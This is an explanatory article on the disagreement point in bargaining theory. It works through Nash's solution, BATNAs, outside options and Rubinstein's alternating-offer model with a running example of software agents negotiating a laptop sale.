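# The disagreement point in automated bargaining: how the outcome of failed talks shapes the deal

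## What is a disagreement point?

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the pair of payoffs, one for each party, that results if the parties fail to reach a deal. For example, a union and an employer who cannot agree on a wage may face a strike, and two firms that cannot agree on a licence carry on without each other's technology. This fallback matters even when talks succeed, because neither side has reason to accept a deal that is worse for it than the fallback. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea to economics in 1950. Negotiation teachers later popularised a closely related idea, the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Both ideas now appear in software, because people have begun to let programs negotiate for them and someone has to specify what happens when the negotiation fails.

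### One laptop, two agents

A buyer values a used laptop at $1,000, meaning that she would be equally happy with the laptop or the money. Its owner values keeping it at $500. Each has an agent, here a piece of software that makes and answers offers on someone's behalf, and the two agents have only the price to settle. The person or organisation an agent negotiates for is its principal, and whoever configures the agent and puts it to use is its deployer. Often one person is both, but if an online marketplace runs the owner's agent for him, the marketplace is the deployer and the owner is the principal.

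Suppose the agents settle on $700. The buyer gains $300, because the laptop is worth $1,000 to the buyer, and the owner gains $200, because it is worth $500 to him. At $900, the buyer would gain $100 and the owner $400. The price determines how the gains are divided, but they total $500 either way. This total gain from agreeing, compared with not agreeing, is the surplus.

Any price above $500 and below $1,000 leaves both people better off than no sale, and these prices make up the zone of possible agreement. At exactly $500, the owner is no better off selling the laptop than keeping it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models negotiate business-school cases against one another and against students, excludes such break-even deals from the zone because an indifferent party may well prefer to walk away and avoid the effort or risk. If the owner valued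 the laptop at $1,100, no price would suit both people and the zone would be empty. Deal-breakers have the same effect. If the buyer's employer forbids second-hand machines, for example, a low price does not help. *PieArena* gives such outcomes a utility of minus infinity.

A concession is a move from one's last offer to one that is better for the other side, so an owner's agent that comes down from $900 to $850 has conceded $50. A party's bargaining weight is the share of the surplus it takes for reasons other than its fallback, such as patience or skill. At a price of $800, the owner takes $300 of the $500 surplus, so his weight is 0.6. The price alone isn't enough to tell a good fallback from a high bargaining weight. An $800 sale could come from an agent that concedes little for an owner who values the laptop at $500, or from an even split with an owner who values it at $600, since the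 surplus is then $400 and half of it brings the price to $800.

### The same case as a picture

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) represents situations like this geometrically. It plots each outcome the two parties could bring about by agreeing as a point, with the buyer's payoff on the horizontal axis and the owner's on the vertical axis. S is the set of all these points, and the disagreement point, d, shows what each party gets without agreement. Formally, a bargaining problem is just the pair (S, d), which leaves out the parties' arguments, their manners and the order in which they speak.

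For the laptop, count the buyer's payoff as the laptop's value minus the price, and the owner's payoff as the value of whatever he ends up holding. A sale at price p then gives the point (1,000 − p, p). As p runs from 0 to 1,000, these points trace a straight line from (1,000, 0) on the horizontal axis to (0, 1,000) on the vertical one. S is that line together with the area beneath it, where the wasteful deals lie (a sale, say, in which both people pay for a courier neither of them needed). No sale gives

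d = (0, 500),

because the buyer has gained nothing and the owner still has a laptop worth $500 to him. The deals that both sides prefer to d are the points of S that lie above it and to its right:

{(u, v) in S : u > 0 and v > 500}.

On the graph they fill a right-angled triangle with corners at (0, 500), (500, 500) and (0, 1,000). The points on its sloping side represent deals at prices between $500 and $1,000. Much of bargaining theory is about where on that slope the parties will end up. The best-known answer is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of their gains over d.

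Nash called the disagreement point "the anticipation of no cooperation", using "anticipation" to mean an expected state of the future, and gave it a utility of zero for both parties. He could do this because a utility scale has no natural zero. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices. Subtracting 500 from each of the owner's payoffs moves d to (0, 0) and shifts the triangle down by the same amount, but the same prices remain acceptable.

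Zero on this scale means gaining nothing from a deal, so a party at zero may still own things of value. In Nash's own example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter small possessions without money. Bill's five things (a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box) are worth 12 to him in total, and Jack's four are worth 6 to Jack. If they fail to trade, each keeps what he has. Nash puts that outcome at the origin of his graph and plots only the gains from trade.

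Nash placed two conditions on S. It must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. He justified this by letting the parties agree on a lottery. The laptop agents, for example, could toss a coin between $600 and $900. S must also be compact, which means roughly that it has limits and includes its own edges, so that a best attainable point exists. Nash allowed payoffs to be counted in dollars where a person's utility rises about in proportion to money over the amounts at stake. That may be a poor approximation for a buyer whose rent is due the day after the sale.

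A stronger idealisation is that each party fully knows the other's preferences, which automated negotiators seldom do. In *PieArena*, each side's utility function and fallback are private. In the laptop case, each agent would likewise know only its own side's figure ($500 for the owner, $1,000 for the buyer) and have to guess the other's, so neither could draw the triangle.

Nash's 1950 model also rules out any action by one party that affects the other without consent, so d is fixed by the situation. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the analysis to cases where threats play a role. Suppose the buyer can bind herself to post a scathing review of the owner unless he sells, and the review would cost him $50. Then d drops from (0, 500) to (0, 450). A disagreement point that the parties set by committing to what they will do if talks fail is called a threat point.

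### BATNA, reservation value, outside option, impasse payoff

The term BATNA comes from *Getting to Yes*, a negotiation manual by Roger Fisher and William Ury. Limbury (2023), in *From theory to practice*, traces it to the 1981 first edition, which advised readers to work out their best alternative before talks begin and to measure any proposed agreement against it. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, also credits the book with the term and traces the underlying idea to game theory's threat and disagreement points. However, a BATNA is not interchangeable with a disagreement point, because a BATNA is something a party would do, while a disagreement point consists of numbers. The terms reservation value, outside option and impasse payoff add to the confusion.

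| Term | What it is | In the laptop case |
|---|---|---|
| BATNA | The best course open to one party if these talks fail | The owner keeps the laptop and goes on using it |
| Reservation value | The worst deal a party should accept, worth exactly as much to it as its BATNA | A walk-away price of $500 for the owner |
| Outside option | An alternative that a party can take by choosing to leave the talks | A repair shop will pay the owner $450 today |
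| Impasse payoff | What a party receives while talks continue without agreement | The use the owner gets from the laptop during another month of haggling |

A party has to estimate its reservation value from its BATNA, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the owner's best alternative is to list the laptop again, with an even chance of selling it for $640 or keeping it, which is worth $500 to him. The expected value is $570, or $550 after subtracting $20 for the bother of relisting. He should turn down anything lower, which fits Sebenius's rule that a minimally acceptable deal must match the expected value of whatever would follow a "no". Zhu and colleagues skip this step by defining the BATNA as a payoff, the highest utility a party can get outside the talks, which is convenient for scoring a benchmark. In this report's terms, that payoff sets the reservation value.

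An outside option is not always a BATNA. The shop's $450 is a real offer, but the owner would do better to keep the laptop, so keeping it remains his BATNA. If the shop offered $560, selling to the shop would become his BATNA and his walk-away price would rise to $560, though the price he gets from the buyer might not rise. A BATNA can also be something other than an outside option. Sebenius describes a negotiator whose finances improve with time while the other side gets closer to bankruptcy; the best alternative to signing now may be to stay at the table and keep refusing. He is also impatient with the common question of what to do with "no BATNA", since some course of action always remains after a refusal, however bad it is.

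The impasse payoff is perhaps the least familiar of the four. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, calls it an inside option and illustrates it with a house sale. Aruna values her house at £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. Aruna's inside option is the benefit she gets each day from living in the house while she and Mohan disagree. Her outside option is a fixed offer from another buyer, and taking it ends her talks with Mohan for good. For a married couple, Muthoo's inside options are the payoffs from staying married and quarrelling, and the outside options are the payoffs from divorce.

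Muthoo (1999), in *Inside Options*, formalizes this. If a seller gets benefit from the object at a rate g and discounts the future at a rate r, keeping it forever is worth g/r, and keeping it through a disagreement of length t is worth (g/r)(1 − e^(−rt)). If the laptop never wears out and gives its owner $10 of use a month, then at a discount rate of 2% a month, keeping it forever is worth 10/0.02 = $500, the figure from the start of the example. Keeping it through one month of deadlock is worth about $9.90. The buyer's impasse payoff could be negative if she has to rent a machine in the meantime.

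Which of these numbers goes into d depends on the kind of failure one has in mind. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) treat impasse as perpetual disagreement, in which offers are refused forever, and model leaving as a separate move, open to a party that has just refused an offer. Talks can also end by accident. In the house sale, Muthoo (2000) imagines a small daily chance that the housing market picks up, after which Aruna would sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000 and Mohan would find another house at a profit of £7,000. Measured against that failure, only £10,000 of the original £20,000 surplus is left to bargain over, and the range of prices that suit both shrinks from £50,000–£70,000 to £53,000–£63,000. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) opens by complaining that modellers had often "naively" entered outside options as the disagreement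 payoffs.

### Where an automated agent holds its fallback

A negotiating agent uses a description of its principal's fallback that someone has written down, because it has no fallback of its own. If an agent fails to sell its principal's laptop, the principal still has the laptop, and nothing of consequence happens to the software.

With a language model, the disagreement point would usually go in the prompt, the written instructions the model receives before the talks (for example, "do not sell for less than $500"). This instruction gives the model a reservation value but not the BATNA behind it. The model can compare offers with $500, but if the repair shop raises its bid to $560 during the talks, the number stays at $500 until someone changes the prompt. A deployer could instead describe the alternatives (the shop pays $450, otherwise the owner keeps the machine) and let the model work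 out the number.

Programmed negotiators more often have a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and a reserved value, which is the score for no agreement. The owner's agent might score a sale at price p as p and no agreement as 500. If the software reads a missing reserved value as zero, the agent will rank a sale at $20 above no sale. This is the "no BATNA" mistake that Sebenius criticizes, and selling at that price would cost the owner $480.

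The third place is the protocol, the rules of the exchange, which may be outside both agents' control. In *PieArena*, the two sides have up to six rounds of free-form messages, and if they don't agree by then, each gets the payoff of its BATNA. Suppose a marketplace instead keeps a $20 deposit from each party whenever talks time out. Then d moves from (0, 500) to (−20, 480), and the prices that both parties prefer to failure run from $480 to $1,020, even though neither agent's instructions have changed. An owner's agent with $500 in its prompt would still turn down a final offer of $490, and its principal would keep a laptop worth $500 to him but lose the $20 deposit.

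## How much does a better fallback change the split?

In the Nash bargaining solution, if two equally skilled parties bargain over money alone, each dollar added to one party's fallback improves that party's deal by 50 cents. The effect is larger for a weak bargainer and smaller for a strong one, and it can disappear if a rule limits the available deals.

### Four axioms and a product

Nash wrote down conditions, or axioms, that a sensible outcome should meet, and proved that only one rule for choosing a point in S meets all of them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the axioms in their modern form:

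- Efficiency (also called Pareto optimality): no other available deal makes one party better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same payoff. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Scale invariance: the units and the zero point of a party's utility scale make no difference to the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some deals become unavailable but the one the parties would have chosen remains, they still choose it.

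Write u1 and u2 for the payoffs of the buyer and the owner, and d1 and d2 for what each gets if talks fail. The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to choose the deal that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2).

The proof that these conditions lead to a product is short. Scale invariance lets us move d to (0, 0) and rescale both utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). Every point of S then lies on or below the line u1 + u2 = 2, because if one lay above it, some mixture of that point and (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. We can then enlarge S to a symmetric region with that line as its upper edge, where efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). By contraction independence, (1, 1) is also the solution for S, because S lies inside the larger region and contains (1, 1).

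With money the rule becomes simple arithmetic. Let T be the total to divide, so that u2 = T − u1. The two gains, u1 − d1 and T − u1 − d2, always add up to T − d1 − d2, which is the surplus. A product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each party gains half the surplus:

u1 = d1 + (T − d1 − d2)/2.

For the laptop, the payoffs are 1,000 − p and p, so T is $1,000. If the buyer has no alternative and the owner would simply keep a machine worth $500 to him, each gains $250 and the price is $750. Suppose that failure would leave the buyer $100 better off than she is now, say because a friend would then give her an old computer. The surplus falls to $400, she gets 100 + 200 = $300, and the price drops to $700. If only the owner's fallback improves by $100, so that keeping the laptop is worth $600 to him, the price rises to $800. (All this assumes that the fallback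 belongs in d, which is not always true of an outside option.)

Rearranged, the formula is u1 = T/2 + (d1 − d2)/2, so the fallbacks affect the split only through their difference. If both improve by $100, the price stays at $750, although the parties have less reason to make a sale. If only the buyer's fallback improves by $100, her payoff rises by $50, but her gain from the deal falls by $50 because she has more without it.

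The money case hardly depends on contraction independence, the most disputed of the axioms. The deals that beat d form a triangle with two equal sides. This triangle is symmetric between the parties when payoffs are measured from d, so efficiency and symmetry together imply the deal at the midpoint of its longest side. The only other assumption is that the parties ignore deals that would leave one of them worse off than failure.

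### When one side bargains better

Dropping symmetry gives the weighted Nash rules, which maximise (u1 − d1)^a (u2 − d2)^(1−a). Here a is the buyer's bargaining weight, a number between 0 and 1, and the owner's is 1 − a. In the money case the result is

u1 = d1 + a(T − d1 − d2).

An extra dollar of fallback gives the buyer that dollar but shrinks the surplus by a dollar, of which she would have taken a. On balance it brings her 1 − a. The same reasoning applies to the owner with his own weight:

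| Owner's bargaining weight | Price if his fallback is worth $500 | Price if it is worth $600 | What the extra $100 brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $600 | $680 | $80 |
| 0.5 | $750 | $800 | $50 |
| 0.8 | $900 | $920 | $20 |

A weak bargainer therefore depends more on its fallback. An owner with a weight of zero gets exactly what he would have had without the sale. An owner with a weight of 1 takes the entire surplus, so his own fallback does not affect what he gets as long as a sale is still worthwhile, but each dollar added to the buyer's fallback costs him a dollar. In general, a strong bargainer gains little from improving its own fallback and loses a lot when the other side improves its own.

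The formula also helps distinguish between the two possible explanations for the $800 sale, a good fallback or a high weight. A $50 improvement in the owner's fallback raises the price to $820 if he started with a $500 fallback and a weight of 0.6, and to $825 if he started with a $600 fallback and an even split. But a $5 difference is hard to detect if prices vary for other reasons.

One possible source of a player's bargaining weight is the willingness to risk losing the deal. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each player picks a level of toughness, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. Equal players split the pie evenly, and a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share.

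### When the frontier is curved

So far each dollar has mattered equally to both people, which made the frontier, the upper edge of S, a straight line. Suppose now that the owner is risk-averse. Count the $500 surplus as one unit, let the buyer take a share x of it, and let the owner's utility be the square root of what remains:

u1 = x and u2 = √(1 − x).

Both start with fallbacks of zero on these scales. Kıbrıs uses the same curve for a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff on the country's imports from the Union.

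Nash's rule maximises x√(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. The buyer gets $333 of the surplus and the price is $667, compared with $750 for an owner who valued every dollar equally. In general, a party does better under Nash's rule when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, so each side has a reason to hide its caution. Kıbrıs reports that when both sides' rankings of the deals are known, each does best under the rule by declaring the least risk-averse version of its preferences.

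Two other rules give different answers on a curve. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed the better known one in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replacing the axiom of contraction independence. The problem with that axiom shows up if the marketplace bans laptop sales below $700. The ban removes only deals that favour the buyer, yet Nash's rule still gives a price of $750 because that price is still available. Luce and Raiffa made this kind of criticism in 1957, and Nash had some misgivings of his own in 1953, as Thomson (2022) notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*.

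The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other side below its fallback. With the $700 ban, and both people counting dollars equally again, the buyer can gain at most $300 and the owner $500. Each gets 62.5% of that, so the price is $812.50. The replacement axiom is a form of monotonicity. It says that if new deals become available and the other side's best payoff stays the same, a party should not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. In an example from *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017), adding new possibilities lowers one player's Nash payoff from 0.7 to 0.65, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff stays at 0.7.

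The other alternative is the equal-gains rule, which economists call the egalitarian solution. It gives both parties the same gain in utility over their fallbacks, as large as S permits. Unlike the other two rules, it is not scale-invariant, so it makes sense only if the buyer's units of utility are comparable with the owner's. Bossert (1994) defends such comparisons in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, arguing that arbitrators make them all the time, for instance when they judge one side's loss less serious than the other's.

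Now let the buyer's fallback rise from 0 to 0.2, which is $100 of the $500, and leave the risk-averse owner's at zero.

| Rule | Buyer's share x when d1 = 0 | Buyer's share x when d1 = 0.2 | Change in price | What the $100 brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.733 | $667 to $633 | $33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.694 | $691 to $653 | $38 |
| Equal gains | 0.618 | 0.725 | $691 to $638 | $53 |

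On the straight frontier, all three rules would have given $50. The Nash response is smaller here because the rule splits any surplus, measured in dollars, two to one in the buyer's favour. This is equivalent to giving her a bargaining weight of 2/3, so each extra dollar of fallback adds a third of a dollar to what she gets from the deal. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, her implied weight is 0.618, and each extra dollar adds about 38 cents. An outside observer therefore can't tell a cautious owner from an unskilled one.

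The Nash weight is the higher of the two because the Nash rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects x = 0.618, where each party gets the same fraction of its best payoff. At that point, moving one more dollar to the buyer would raise her gain by a larger percentage than it would cut the owner's, so the product would increase.

The buyer's new fallback cuts her gain by 0.2 and leaves the owner's unchanged, so under the equal-gains rule the price has to move until the gains match again. Her share rises by 0.107, which adds 0.107 to her gain and takes 0.093 from the owner's, closing the 0.2 gap. Her share rises by more than half of the 0.2 because, at these shares, losing a dollar lowers the owner's utility by less than gaining a dollar raises hers.

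I would not read much into equal gains having the largest response, a reader might think, and the arithmetic supports the doubt.

Measuring the owner's utility in units half as large, so that u2 = 2√(1 − x), does not change his preferences. With these units, the better fallback raises the buyer's equal-gains share from 0.828 to 0.883, so a $100 improvement in the fallback gets the buyer $27 more in the deal, the smallest increase under the three solutions. The change of units does not affect the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky figures.

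The choice of rule can matter more than it does here. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, set each party's best payoff to 1 and looked for the problem on which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ most. In that problem, Nash's rule gives (0.5, 1) and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives (0.667, 0.667), a distance of about 0.37.

### Does a better fallback always help?

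Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, checked what the best-known rules give a party when its fallback improves and everything else stays fixed. Under all three rules described above, that party never ends up with less. If there are only two parties, the other cannot gain, because one party can get more along the frontier only if the other gets less.

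A rule that never gives a party less when its fallback improves may still give it no more. In the marketplace that bans sales below $700, the first $100 of fallback lowers the buyer's price from $750 to $700 under Nash's rule. A second $100 brings her nothing, because the price cannot fall further. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses a stricter requirement, that a party's payoff must always rise when its fallback does. For two parties, only the equal-gains rule satisfies that requirement together with contraction independence and some standard conditions.

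With three or more parties, one party can benefit from another's fallback. Suppose the buyer and a flatmate will share the laptop and pay half the price each, and that sharing it is worth $500 to each of them. The owner still values keeping it at $500. With no other alternatives, Nash's rule gives a price of $667, and all three gain $167. If the buyer alone then gets a fallback worth $50, the price falls to $647 and the flatmate's gain rises to $176, even though the flatmate's own fallback is unchanged. The flatmate benefits because the two must pay equal amounts. If all three could pass money among themselves freely, each would take a third of the surplus, and the buyer's $50 fallback would raise her payoff by $33 and cost the others $17 each.

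Thomson found that both Nash's rule and Kalai–Smorodinsky can reward bystanders in this way, but that equal gains cannot. Bossert adds that under equal gains everyone else loses the same amount. In the flatmate case, the owner and the flatmate each drop from $167 to $133, but the sale price needed to satisfy the buyer would leave the flatmate with $183. The flatmate would have to throw away $50 to keep the gains equal. Three people, or their agents, seem unlikely to agree to that.

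A single disagreement point also leaves out what some of the parties in a larger group could achieve without the rest. Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that the Nash solution is sometimes unstable because a subgroup can do better by abandoning the general compromise.

### When nobody knows the fallback yet

Fallbacks often depend on future events. Suppose that tomorrow both people will learn whether keeping the laptop is worth $500 or $600 to the owner, with even chances. If they wait, they will agree on a price of $750 or $800, which averages $775. If they settle today using the expected fallback of $550, the price is also $775. With a straight frontier and equal weights, waiting makes no difference on average.

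Thomson and Chun (1990) studied this kind of problem in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*. Their central condition is disagreement point concavity. As Bossert and Peters (1999) explain in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, it requires that the parties like settling now, based on their expected fallbacks, at least as much as waiting until the uncertainty is resolved. This is attractive to anyone designing a procedure, because otherwise one side has a reason to stall.

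Nash's rule does not always pass this test. With the $700 minimum price, suppose the buyer's fallback is equally likely to turn out to be worth nothing or $200. If the parties wait to find out, the price is $750 if the fallback is worth nothing and $700 if it is worth $200, or $725 on average. If they settle now on the expected $100, the price is $700, so the owner would rather wait. Bossert and Peters (2022), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, show that even a weaker version of the condition leads to the proportional rules, which keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio (one to one for equal gains). Other conditions allow more rules. For two parties, Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, arrives at a family that includes both Nash and equal gains.

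These results assume that a deal will be better than no deal however the uncertainty turns out. If there were an even chance that a collector would offer the owner $1,200, and his expected fallback were therefore $850, a deal today would set the price at $925 and leave the buyer with a gain of $75. If they waited to see whether the collector made the offer, the owner would average $975 and the buyer's gain would average $125. Both should wait, because half the time the collector would pay more than the laptop is worth to the buyer.

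### Do real bargainers obey the axioms?

There is no obvious reason why bargaining agents should follow the axioms. Agents violate efficiency when they fail to agree even though a profitable price exists. An owner's agent violates contraction independence if it lowers its price further after the marketplace rules out its highest prices, even though the likely deal was still available. How much these violations matter depends on how the theory is used. Kıbrıs distinguishes between reading a bargaining rule as a description of what negotiators do and as advice to an arbitrator. Violations count against the description, but an arbitrator could still want to follow the axioms.

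The best defence of the description is that the formula can be derived without the axioms. Nash derived it again in 1953 from a game in which both players name their demands at once, and Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky derived it in 1986 from alternating offers between very patient players. The bargainers in these models pursue only their own payoffs, but they have to know a good deal about each other, and that assumption is harder to give up.

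In *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information*, Van Damme and Lang (2025) study parties who know everything except each other's fallbacks, and who both know that a deal is better than none. If the frontier is straight and the procedure always ends in an efficient deal, a party's expected payoff cannot depend on its fallback. Suppose only the laptop's owner knows whether keeping it is worth $500 or $600 to him. If a claim of $600 reliably brought $800 and a claim of $500 brought $750, every owner would claim $600. A higher fallback can raise the owner's price by 50 cents on the dollar only if he can prove his fallback, or if owners who claim a high one sometimes lose the sale.

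## When does an alternative change nothing?

In the Nash formula, every dollar added to a party's fallback improves its deal, provided that the fallback belongs in the disagreement point d, but many alternatives do not belong there. If the buyer can get another laptop only by ending talks with this owner, that alternative may not affect the price, even if both sides know about it. This argument comes from a model in which the parties take turns making offers.

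### Offers in turn

Ariel Rubinstein published the model in 1982. Two players have a sum of money to divide. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal one period later. The game has no last round, and a refused offer does not bind the player who made it. The only pressure to agree is impatience. A dollar received one period from now is worth δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

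For the laptop, the sum is the $500 surplus. The owner keeps using the laptop while the agents bargain, so he loses only part of his gain from the sale if they take longer to agree.

Suppose that whoever proposes can always secure a share x of the surplus. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer next period and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and has no reason to offer more. The rest is the proposer's own share:

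x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the side that opens gets 52.6% of the surplus. The price is $763 if the owner's agent opens and $737 if the buyer's does. With δ = 0.99, the two prices are $751 and $749, and as δ approaches 1, both approach $750, the price in Nash's solution. Shorter periods between offers bring δ closer to 1. If both people discount the future at 2% a month and their agents exchange one offer an hour, the advantage of opening is about a third of a cent.

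This solution depends on ruling out empty threats. Suppose the owner's agent announces that it will always refuse less than $900. If the buyer's agent believes this, it can do no better than pay $900, and the same reasoning would support any other price in the zone of possible agreement. But if the buyer's agent offers $890 anyway, the owner gains $390 by accepting, while holding out for $900 next period is worth only 0.9 × $400 = $360 to him. An agent that serves his interests would take the $890, so the buyer's agent should not believe the announcement. Game theorists call an outcome that doesn't rely on empty threats at any stage a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

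Rubinstein proved that his game has only one such equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues, in their 1989 survey, give a short proof that Shaked and Sutton devised. Let M be the largest share a proposer gets in any equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder can't hope for more than δM by refusing, so a proposer can always keep at least 1 − δM. A responder can also count on at least δm, so no proposer keeps more than 1 − δm. Hence

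m ≥ 1 − δM and M ≤ 1 − δm.

Combining the two inequalities shows that M is at most 1/(1 + δ) and m is at least 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

The more patient player gets a larger share of the surplus. When periods are very short, the players' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. A buyer who discounts at 1% a month gets two-thirds of the surplus against an owner who discounts at 2%, which lowers the price to $667. The model thus gives one source for the bargaining weights in the Nash formula.

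### The threat to leave

Now suppose the buyer has an outside option. After refusing an offer, she can leave and buy a different machine, which would make her $100 better off than she is today. Her agent threatens to do this unless the price drops to $700. The buyer would be giving up a gain of about $250 to get $100, so the owner's agent can ignore the threat and the price stays at $750.

If the other machine would make her $300 better off, she would leave rather than pay $750. The owner has to match that alternative, so the price falls to $700. He does not have to beat it, because her only other choice is to keep bargaining, which would gain her no more than leaving.

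Under the outside option principle, a party's outside option affects the deal only if it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining without it. The party then gets the value of the outside option, and the other side gets the rest. If both parties have outside options that good, they make no deal.

Economists call this prediction "deal-me-out". Under the rival prediction, "split-the-difference", the alternatives are the disagreement payoffs, so each party gets the value of its alternative plus half of what remains.

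| What the buyer gains by leaving | Price under deal-me-out | Price under split-the-difference |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $750 | $750 |
| $100 | $750 | $700 |
| $250 | $750 | $625 |
| $300 | $700 | $600 |
| $400 | $600 | $550 |

Under split-the-difference, each extra dollar that the buyer's alternative is worth lowers the price by 50 cents. Under deal-me-out, the first 250 dollars don't change the price, and each dollar after that lowers it by a full dollar. Under this second rule, a buyer with a poor alternative gains nothing from improving it slightly, but a buyer who already has a good one has reason to keep looking.

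For the same reason, the owner may get nothing extra from the buyer when the repair shop raises its bid to $560. He could expect $750 from her anyway, so the shop would have to bid more than that to make a difference.

The threshold is lower for a weak bargainer. If impatience leaves the buyer with a third of the surplus, or $167, an alternative worth $200 lowers the price from $833 to $800. An alternative that does not affect the price still sets a walk-away price, which is $900 for a buyer with $100 available elsewhere.

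### Delay or breakdown

Talks can also end without anyone choosing to end them. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of the alternating-offer game. In the first, the players are impatient; in the second, they do not mind waiting, but after each refusal there is a small chance that the talks will collapse for good. As the loss from one more refusal shrinks towards zero, both versions lead to a Nash bargaining solution, but with different disagreement points. The disagreement point d consists of the impasse payoffs in the first version and of what the players get after a breakdown in the second.

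If each refusal carries a 10% risk of ending the talks, the buyer with the $100 alternative may end up with it, even though she would never choose it over a $250 gain. The better the alternative, the less she risks by refusing an offer. The calculation is the same as before, with 0.9 in place of δ and the buyer's gain measured from $100. The price is $711 if the owner's agent opens and $689 if the buyer's does. As the risk shrinks, both prices approach $700, the split-the-difference price. Even a very small risk of breakdown can therefore give the alternative its full effect on the price, as long as neither side minds waiting.

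Usually both pressures are present. Binmore and colleagues cover this case in the 1989 survey. If talks break down at a rate λ and a party discounts the future at a rate ρ, that party's breakdown payoff enters d at a fraction

λ/(λ + ρ)

of its value. Let both people discount at 2% a month. If the talks break down at a rate of 0.2% a month, the buyer's $100 counts as only $9 and the price is $745. At 2% a month it counts as $50, which gives a price of $725. At 18% it counts as $90, and the price is $705. So the effect of an alternative depends less on how likely a breakdown is than on how that risk compares with the cost of waiting.

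Economists who study wage talks commonly skip this step and put outside options straight into d. According to the 1989 survey, d for bargaining during a strike should instead be what each side receives while the strike lasts, such as the workers' strike pay. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* similarly criticizes legal scholars for often assuming that the parties split the joint benefit of an agreement equally even when they have outside options.

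### The 1989 experiment

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the two predictions in *An Outside Option Experiment*. Pairs of participants took turns proposing how to split £7, which shrank by 10% after each refusal. The player who responded first could leave after refusing an offer. Depending on the treatment, leaving was worth nothing, £2 or £4, and this amount shrank at the same rate.

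If we ignore the small advantage of moving first, deal-me-out predicts that the player with the option will get £3.50 in the first two treatments and £4 in the third. Split-the-difference predicts £3.50, £4.50 and £5.50. The results favoured deal-me-out. Players with a £2 option tended to settle for about half the money, much like players with no option, and those with a £4 option tended to get roughly £4.

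The experiment is good evidence against split-the-difference in talks that end only when someone chooses to leave. It is weaker evidence that the participants reasoned as Rubinstein's players do. Someone who wanted to divide the money as evenly as possible, without leaving the other player worse off than by walking out, would also have offered £3.50, £3.50 and £4. The experiment can't distinguish that norm from strategic reasoning, because both lead to the same deals in every treatment.

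The experiment also left open whether people switch to split-the-difference when a breakdown is outside their control. *Do people exploit their bargaining power?* (Binmore, Morgan and colleagues, 1991) took up that comparison. The good fit may not extend far beyond the original design. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the discount factor, the options, the risk of termination and the first mover together. Its data largely refuted the theory's predictions, although larger predicted differences still tended to go with larger observed ones.

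### When the principle fails

The outside option principle depends on when a player may leave. In the game described above, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has one last chance to keep the talks going. The 1989 survey contrasts this with a market in which traders make quick deals by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. Shaked found that this version has several equilibria, including some in which a player can credibly call an offer final.

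Suppose the buyer's alternative is worth $100, the shop will pay the owner $550, and each agent can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer. The owner's agent asks for $900 and intends to leave if the buyer's agent refuses. This threat is credible if the owner's agent expects the buyer's agent to respond with a final offer of $550, because staying would then bring the owner no more than selling to the shop. The buyer gains $100 whether she pays $900 or goes elsewhere, so she may as well pay. If her agent makes the first offer instead, the same reasoning gives a price of $550. But $750 is also possible, because if both sides expect to settle there, neither has a reason to leave.

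In the equilibria with final offers, the side that makes the first offer gets everything above the value of the other side's alternative. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compared the two exit rules in the laboratory. The results matched the theory once the analysis allowed for participants who dislike unequal outcomes.

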